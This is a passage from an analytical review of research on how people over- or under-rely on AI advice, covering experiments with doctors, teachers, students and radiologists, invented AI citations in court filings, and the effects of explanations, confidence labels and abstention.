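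If doctors can't tell which AI recommendations to doubt, one remedy is to flag them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. Each doctor worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group had the same recommendations but also saw two cues whenever they opened one. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and the second was a numerical rating of that particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

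According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, another registry site, the light's color depended on the average confidence rating that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that but under 100%, and green meant that all three ratings were 100%. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendation, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

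Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and two models are 95% and 90% confident in a recommendation. If the third model's confidence is 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If it is 60%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange, although the third model is much less confident than the other two. Orange would therefore cover advice ranging from nearly certain recommendations to ones the models disagree about.

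Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the loss that planted errors caused in the first trial, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things. The interval is also wide, so the benefit could be too small to matter much or large enough to make up for nearly all of that loss.

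The 7.6-point figure doesn't separate cases with wrong advice from those with right advice. The researchers designed the cues to stop doctors from accepting bad recommendations. If the gain is an average over all six cases and came only from the three with flawed advice, it would average about 15 points on those three. But the cues might also have made doctors more willing to follow sound advice that didn't get a red light. Either effect would be good for patients, but only the first would reduce overreliance. The researchers planned to compare results across the three colors, which is the right way to distinguish the two effects.

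A comparison by color would also help show what happens when the light is wrong. A red light on a sound recommendation could push a doctor toward a worse diagnosis. A green light on a flawed recommendation could be more harmful than no light, because two AI outputs would support the same mistake. The strict rule for green makes this less likely but can't rule it out, and the overall gain doesn't show how doctors would respond to a wrong light. Some may have read the flagged advice more carefully. Others may have rejected whatever was red and accepted the rest, in which case they were still relying on AI, but on the light rather than the recommendation.

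The light probably performed better on planted errors than it would in a hospital. When researchers insert a mistake into an answer, the models rating it may still be able to produce the correct answer, which helps them detect the mistake. GPT-5.1 is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar texts. The light would then fail on the cases where doctors need it most. A trial that used the model's natural errors would test the light much better.

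Qazi and colleagues gave doctors both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because doctors can learn from a general accuracy figure how often to be suspicious, but not in which cases. General warnings also didn't help people in Peters and Scharlau's image-classification study.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

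A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT may not be doing so mainly because it came from an AI, since people also accept wrong recommendations from colleagues. To measure the effect of the AI source, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have made it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their subject, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the work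 deserved.

They measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. If a teacher left the 5 unchanged, the gap was 3 points.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

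When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, in a statistical model that accounts for county, subject and teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the two rows of the table are weak evidence on their own that the direction of the error matters. But Goulas and colleagues also analyzed all the teachers together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

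Most of the failure to correct the marks had nothing to do with AI, so a school that replaced its AI grader with a second teacher would still have most of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, which is 46% of the original 3-point error. When the mark was labelled as AI-generated, 53% of the error remained. Teachers corrected lenient marks even less, leaving 60% or more of the error under either label. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and these teachers did so even with the correct answers listed beside the work.

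An AI label protects a harsh mark but not a lenient one. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says this is because people see strictness in an AI as competence but give a lenient AI less benefit of the doubt. In the paper, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability appear to explain about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks.

This explanation fits poorly with the rest of the data. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. If they thought the AI was the worse grader, it would be odd for them to defer to it because of its competence. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the analysis suggestive, and it is the weakest part of the paper.

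Teachers' general skepticism about AI grading did little to protect students. Their average willingness to let AI grade was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, so the results don't establish that enthusiasts make worse supervisors. But they give no sign that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its errors, and the trial of AI-trained doctors suggests the same.

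The grading experiment had low stakes. Teachers earned half a euro for charity by completing the survey, no real student's mark depended on their answer, and the typical participant finished in about seven minutes. They might have been more careful with a real student, but they would also have had a lot of other work and no list showing which answers were right.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

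Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and page numbers, and lawyers have been citing them in court filings since at least 2023. Lawyers do have something at stake, and the mistake is easy to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation and see whether the decision exists.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of rulings in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. There are some exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count was 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal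 data.

Many of these cases don't involve a professional. In the American entries, Vaquill counted 885 people representing themselves and 587 entries involving a lawyer. Entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. This may be because more lawyers use AI, because judges have learned to look for invented cases, or both. We can't tell from the database what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, since nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

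One of the most serious rulings is *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia issued on May 5, 2026. Charlotin lists two invented decisions and two misrepresented ones, and names both a prosecutor and a judge as the users of AI. The tool is unknown. The prosecutor and the judge could each have looked up the decisions, but the invented ones still reached the state's highest court. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. It also issued an admonishment, imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it, and required 12 hours of legal training.

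No experiment explains why lawyers skip such a simple check, but there are several plausible reasons. The first is that, before language models, a citation with a case name, court, year and page number almost always came from a real decision. An invented citation has the same details, so an experienced reader sees no reason to doubt it.

Checking one citation is quick, but checking all of them takes much longer and usually finds nothing. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and one in every 200 is invented. About nine briefs in ten would have no invented cases. A lawyer who checked every citation in ten briefs would spend nearly seven hours to find, on average, one invented case. At $300 an hour, that time is worth $2,000. By Vaquill's count, the median amount among American lawyers who had to pay over invented cases was $3,000, so checking would be worth it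 if every invented case led to a payment. A lawyer who expects most of them to go unnoticed could decide that checking isn't worth it, at least until they consider the client or the possibility of suspension.

Lawyers also get little feedback until it is too late. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people overrode wrong answers more often when they had money at stake and learned immediately whether they were right. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief and hears no complaint doesn't find out whether it was accurate, but feels safer filing the next one unchecked.

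Specialist legal AI products also hallucinate, though some lawyers may think that buying one solves the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

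Courts have faulted some lawyers for more than believing a convincing AI answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the judge fined the lawyers $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance", meaning that they had avoided finding out the truth. Courts have also punished lawyers for what they did after someone pointed out a problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

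Software can do much of the checking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and a program that looks up every citation before filing would remove most of the effort that leads lawyers to skip the check. It would be less useful against other errors in the database, such as invented quotations from real decisions and real decisions that don't support the point. To catch a decision that doesn't support the point, someone has to do the work the lawyer hoped the AI had done, which is to read the decision and understand the argument.

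## How explanations and stated confidence change what people accept

A doctor with twelve minutes per case, or a lawyer who hasn't read the decisions cited in a brief, has to judge AI output partly by how it looks. Many AI systems give reasons for their answers, and some also show how confident they are. Either might help people decide what to accept, but reasons may make people readier to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out whether reasons or stated confidence help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to measure how often people accept each kind of answer separately.

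### The same explanation, for better and worse

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how explanations affect the use of AI advice among 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in China. Each student worked through 15 written cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The paper calls these decisions diagnostic, but the students were asked which of five drugs to prescribe. They first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. About half of the students saw the advice with a paragraph of medical reasoning, and the rest saw only the advice. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test.

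Accuracy in this experiment means the average percentage that students gave to the right drug after the advice. When the AI was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives:

net effect = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = +3.3 points

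So explanations helped on average, mostly because the AI was right much more often than wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than 44% of the time.

The average looks different once the decisions are split by the student's first answer.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
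|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made a large difference in only two of these situations. They added about 14 points when the student was wrong and the AI offered a correction, and took away about 14 points when the student was right and the AI gave bad advice. The averages imply that the first situation came up in roughly 29% of decisions and the second in roughly 8%. Because the first was more common, explanations helped on average, but most of their harm fell on decisions where the student was the only safeguard against the AI's mistake. Hospitals have these decisions in mind when they insist on keeping a doctor in charge.

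Even when bad advice came without an explanation, though, students who had started out right gave the right drug only 35.7% of the time afterward. So explanations weren't the main reason that students gave up right answers.

### Why a wrong explanation persuades

According to Khanna and colleagues, a language model writes equally convincing explanations whether it is right or wrong, but readers treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. They express this as a departure from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. In their model, a student who sees a recommendation updates like this:

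new odds on the recommended drug = old odds × 10.8 × w

The 10.8 is a likelihood ratio, which means the AI is 10.8 times as likely to recommend a drug when that drug is right as when another one is. An AI with 73% accuracy recommends the right drug 73% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 6.75% of the time, and 73 divided by 6.75 is 10.8. The extra weight that the explanation adds is w, which is larger when the explanation seems better or the reader is more easily swayed. If explanations are equally good whether the recommendation is right or wrong, w should be 1.

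Suppose a student puts a 60% probability on the right drug and 10% on each of the others, and the AI recommends a wrong one. With w at 1, the probability for the recommended drug rises to 55% and the probability for the right one falls to 30%. Even a perfect reasoner would lose this much confidence in the right drug if they knew only that the AI is right 73% of the time. To do better, the student would need some sign that this particular recommendation was wrong. If a fluent explanation doubles w, the recommended drug rises to 71% and the right one falls to 20%.

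The students' actual updates implied that they treated the AI as more accurate than it was. With explanations, they updated as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. Students had some sense of which advice was right, since they relied on it more, but explanations did little to widen that gap.

Explanations also raised students' confidence, from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. The scale runs from 0.2, which means giving every drug the same chance, to 1, which means certainty about one drug. Because confidence rose more when the AI was wrong, it became a slightly worse guide to which decisions needed a second look.

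The weak point in this account is its assumption that explanations are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong. The experiment varied whether students saw an explanation, but the analysis doesn't use any measure of how convincing each one was. The results fit the assumption, but they would also fit explanations that were slightly worse when the AI was wrong, if students didn't notice the difference.

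### Who lost the most

Khanna and colleagues also divided students by how accurate and how confident their first answers were.

| First answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | about +2 |
| Accurate but unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Inaccurate but confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Inaccurate and unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

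Students who were accurate but unsure lost the most when the AI was wrong, falling from 22.4% to 10.0%. Khanna and colleagues think these students knew enough to doubt the bad advice but were too unsure of their own view to resist a persuasive argument for another one. The students who gained the most were confident and often mistaken, and the explanations led many of them to correct their mistakes.

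Accurate students' scores could also fall further. The inaccurate but confident group was at 8.6% after wrong advice without explanations, so it couldn't have fallen by 12 points. This explains only part of the pattern, because the accurate but unsure students also lost the most in proportion to where they started. But the net loss of 0.7 points is far too small to distinguish from zero in groups of this size. The paper also lists a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter of students, but the effects it gives for that quarter (a gain of 4.2 when the AI was right and a loss of 10.0 when it was wrong) work out to a net gain of about 0.4. It's fair to say that good students benefit less from explanations, but the evidence that explanations harm them overall is weak.

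The proposed remedy is to give explanations only to less accurate students. Khanna and colleagues estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for giving explanations to everyone. The comparison looks mistaken, because the 4.7 points appear to be the average gain among only the less accurate half of students. Averaged over all students, the gain would be about 2.4 points, which is less than the gain from explaining to everyone.

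Their other proposal, to explain only when the AI is highly confident, has the same problem, because it would cover just 52% of cases. It also depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases that passed the confidence threshold, barely more than its 73.4% overall.

### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Experienced doctors may benefit more from explanations than students do, and some kinds of explanation may be more useful than others. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single answer with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five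 possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare answer added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The next table shows how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses and overrode right ones. The ranges come from separate figures for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

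| Format | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Overrode a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| Ranked list of five (top diagnosis) | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranked list did badly in both columns. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five diagnoses gives doctors an illusion of completeness, so they stop looking for others. This is surprising because doctors are taught to list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but reading someone else's list may not have the same effect as writing their own.

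Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only an answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the ranked list. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept right diagnoses. That is still better than the effect on the medical students, who accepted more right and wrong advice alike when given explanations.

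Some of the advantage also came from differences in GPT-4's accuracy rather than from how its answers were presented. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single answer, and 65% when it gave a ranked list and only the top diagnosis counted. The reasoning format still had an advantage in a statistical analysis that adjusted for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the advantage was not significant. As in the Lahore trial, there were also few errors to study, with four wrong diagnoses shown to the reasoning group and five and seven to the other groups. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including the one that read its reasoning.

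### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the reader can check it against something else. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a lesion can look at the scan, but a medical student who reads that statins should come first for a very high-risk patient may find nothing in the case description to check that against.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found very different effects on two kinds of puzzle. In their first experiment, 27 students tried to find the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1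 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, although an experiment this small could miss a modest effect on accuracy.

Another 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They all saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong, but each group of 20 saw different information alongside them.

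| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI right | Corrected it when AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations led students to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. The students were the only group to beat the 60% that ChatGPT-5 scored alone, but they still missed more than half of the model's errors.

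Cohen and colleagues suggest that the type of puzzle matters because LSAT questions and their explanations are both made of words, so a student can check the model's argument against the passage and find the step that doesn't follow. With the visual puzzles, the student first has to turn sentences back into shapes. In a third experiment, with 100 students and the visual puzzles, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. The type of puzzle may not be the whole reason, because the visual and verbal experiments also used different models, and four wrong LSAT answers are too few to settle the question.

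### When the advice comes with a confidence level

Stated confidence takes less effort to use than an explanation. Readers don't have to check an argument and can just look at a number, a word or a colored light, like the one Qazi and colleagues tested on doctors.

The medical-student experiment also tested this by showing some students one recommended drug and others GPT-4o's top two with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%.

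| What students saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did more harm when students saw probabilities, lowering performance on wrong advice by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points without probabilities. Students who saw probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those who saw only one drug, with or without explanations, but explanations removed most of that advantage. Some of the advantage may have come from the second drug shown with the probabilities, which was sometimes the right one. Students who saw probabilities also gave less weight to the AI's first choice when it was right.

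A confidence level can only help if it is related to whether the answer is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels that matched the accuracy of the advice and labels that didn't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, the confidence was medium.

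Advice with fitting labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Advice with reversed labels raised it by 2, which may be no gain at all. People who had started out right abandoned their answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong and highly confident, but only about one time in eight when it was wrong with low confidence. Low confidence also led people to reject good advice. When the AI was right with low confidence, about four in five of the people who had started out wrong stayed wrong, compared with nearly two in five when its confidence was high. (The paper gives odds, so these shares are approximate.)

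The fitting labels in this experiment were never misleading, which is a much higher standard than the good calibration Fregosi and colleagues describe. A calibrated system that is right 90% of the time when it reports high confidence will still be wrong in one of every ten such cases. The reversed labels were always misleading, and real systems fall somewhere between the two.

The other limitation is that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and confidence label on each, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. The results hint at this, because people abandoned right answers even less often after wrong advice with medium confidence than after wrong advice with low confidence.

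### How much a good confidence signal adds

The reversed labels lacked metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied this sensitivity by degrees. Their 110 participants watched colored dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colors was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer with its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs and was shown the correct answer each time.

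In the table, a sensitivity of 0.50 means that the AI's confidence is useless, and 1 would be perfect.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's stated confidence gave no indication of whether it was right, people did about as well as if they had copied its answer every time. When its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, they did 12 points better than the AI and 25 points better than they had alone, though the AI was no more accurate than before. The AI in the last row was wrong on 45% of trials, yet it helped people as much as the best of the others.

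The formula for team accuracy in the first section explains this last result. If people could resolve every disagreement correctly, they would take the AI's answer whenever it was right and use their own when it was wrong. Then r and s would both be 1, and the formula would reduce to a + (1 − a)h. This gives 84% for the AI with 66% accuracy and people with 53%, and 81% for the AI with 55% accuracy and people with 57%. An AI that is much less accurate but clearly signals its mistakes therefore lowers the pair's accuracy only slightly, because people can replace many of those mistakes with correct answers. This stops working when people are close to guessing. In the theoretical model that Li and Steyvers use, someone with nothing to contribute should follow the most accurate AI.

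Two conditions made this easier than most real decisions. People had 100 rounds of feedback to learn what the AI's confidence meant, and the researchers chose how informative that confidence was. Developers can fairly easily fix a model that is too confident across the board by rescaling its confidence scores after training. But rescaling doesn't help a model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, because equal scores stay equal. Li and Steyvers note that making confidence more informative usually requires changing the model or its training.

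### Showing the two most likely answers

When a model's confidence is low, it can show people more than one answer and let them choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on the questions where the model was least confident, which ranged from scientific knowledge to spotting deception. Several people recruited online answered each question, and the majority answer counted. They were right on 28.4% of the 122 test questions without help, and on 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

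The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The second gain isn't statistically significant, so Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones. That seems right but incomplete. The model was wrong on most of these questions, so the 5.3-point gain, if real, accounts for about a third of the total improvement.

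People tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the first was wrong and the second was right, which is when a second answer should help most. The radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses also stuck closely to the top one. In both experiments, listing alternatives did little to stop people from following a wrong first choice.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether software could use confidence to decide which questions to give to people and which to leave to the model. Across all 952 test questions, the best rule was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. One reason for the small gain is that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, like that of the first AI in the dot experiment. Results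 might be better with another model, or with experts, since the participants were lay people and many questions required specialist knowledge.

### When the system declines to answer

A system can also withhold advice when it isn't sure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's willingness to take the advice they do get. In the experiment, 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. One group's AI gave advice every time. The other group's AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Participants in that group were told beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, but the researchers actually chose those two decisions at random.

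On the last two decisions, both groups got advice. Among the 30% or so who rated their own financial expertise highest, 38.2% switched to the AI's recommendation if it had always given advice, and 53.3% switched if it had sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, earlier silence lowered the share from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference in how silence affected the self-rated experts and everyone else was statistically significant, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

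Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts reacted this way because people who trust their own judgment get tired of the mental effort of reconciling it with each recommendation. But the AI that always gave advice was also more irritating. Each decision had two equally good options, and when someone had already chosen one, this AI could still recommend the other, while the other group's AI stayed silent. Confident participants may have learned to ignore an AI that kept disputing good choices. If so, fewer pointless objections would work as well as silence.

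The AI's advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting it was never a mistake. Some exploratory results suggest that self-rated experts were more willing to accept advice that improved their decision when the AI sometimes stayed silent, which would be useful wherever experts dismiss good recommendations. But the experiment can't show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. That is a real possibility with a system that gives no answer when its confidence is low, because its remaining wrong answers would be high-confidence ones and users would have reason to think that any answer it gives is correct.

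## Doctors who give correct AI predictions too little weight

Most of the experiments so far measured how often people follow an AI system that is wrong. When a hospital's system is more accurate than most of its doctors, the worry is instead that doctors will discount its correct predictions, as the self-rated financial experts did when an AI advised them on every decision. Two experiments, one with radiologists and one with family doctors, compared the weight doctors gave an AI with the weight they should have given it. In both, doctors gave the AI too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice.

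### An AI that beat most radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, without using the clinical history.

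For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital system assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated assessments show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

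CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, CheXpert gave the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' would have done so 88% of the time.

Yet seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They moved their probabilities toward the predictions, closing about 18% of the average gap between the two. They had studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output before starting, and only 16% said afterward that the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

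Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the correct answers, which suggests that doctors can contribute something the AI doesn't have.

### What counted as correct

An answer counted as correct in this experiment if it agreed with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray along with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave it averaged above 50%.

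There is often no better standard. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Even where a definitive test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the disease, so the confirmed cases are a skewed sample.

If most of the five specialists missed something, a radiologist who noticed it would be scored as less accurate. The standard may also make clinical history look more useful than it is, since the specialists had read the same notes. It makes the comparison harder for the AI, which hadn't read them.

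Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they left out borderline cases and when they replaced the specialists' opinions with those of the other participants, so a few ambiguous X-rays probably don't explain the lack of improvement. But all of these standards still consist of radiologists' opinions, so they can't reveal errors that radiologists tend to make.

### When the predictions helped and when they harmed

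The average of roughly zero combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the AI was unsure, with a probability of roughly 20% to 60%. Very high predictions were too rare to say much about.

The radiologists' own confidence also seemed to matter, since the AI helped when they had been unsure without it and harmed them when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is less convincing than the one found by sorting cases by the AI's prediction, because people who read the same X-ray twice don't give exactly the same answer. Someone whose first answer was extreme will tend to give a more moderate one next time, with or without an AI, and someone whose first answer was 50% can hardly get further from the truth. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

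The AI helped some radiologists more than others, and 48% improved on average. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined what distinguished those who gained more, using the same 227 radiologists but 15 findings instead of two. Across the 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as one would expect, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between their average confidence and their accuracy also gained more.

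This fits the idea that people need to know how good they are before they can tell when to defer. But the evidence is fragile, because the link was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in finer detail, by comparing confidence with accuracy within ten bands.

### How to combine two readings of one X-ray

To explain why a good AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule. Their model has the same starting point as the one for medical students in the previous section, in which a recommendation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. But it gives separate weights to the doctor's own evidence and the AI's:

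new odds = (odds from the doctor's own evidence)ᵈ × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)ᵇ

The weights d and b are exponents. A weight of 1 means the doctor uses the evidence in full, 0 means they ignore it, and one half means they take its square root. Bayes' rule requires both weights to be 1. If b is less than d, the doctor gives the AI too little weight compared with their own evidence, which is called automation neglect.

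The likelihood ratio should also measure only what the AI's prediction adds to the doctor's own reading. The doctor and the AI look at the same image, so part of the prediction reflects things the doctor has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues use the term signal dependence neglect for the mistake of treating the prediction as separate evidence, which in effect counts the same image twice.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks the probability of disease is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI then gives a high probability. For someone who hadn't seen the X-ray, this prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4. But the prediction is based largely on the same shadow, so for the radiologist the ratio is only 1.5.

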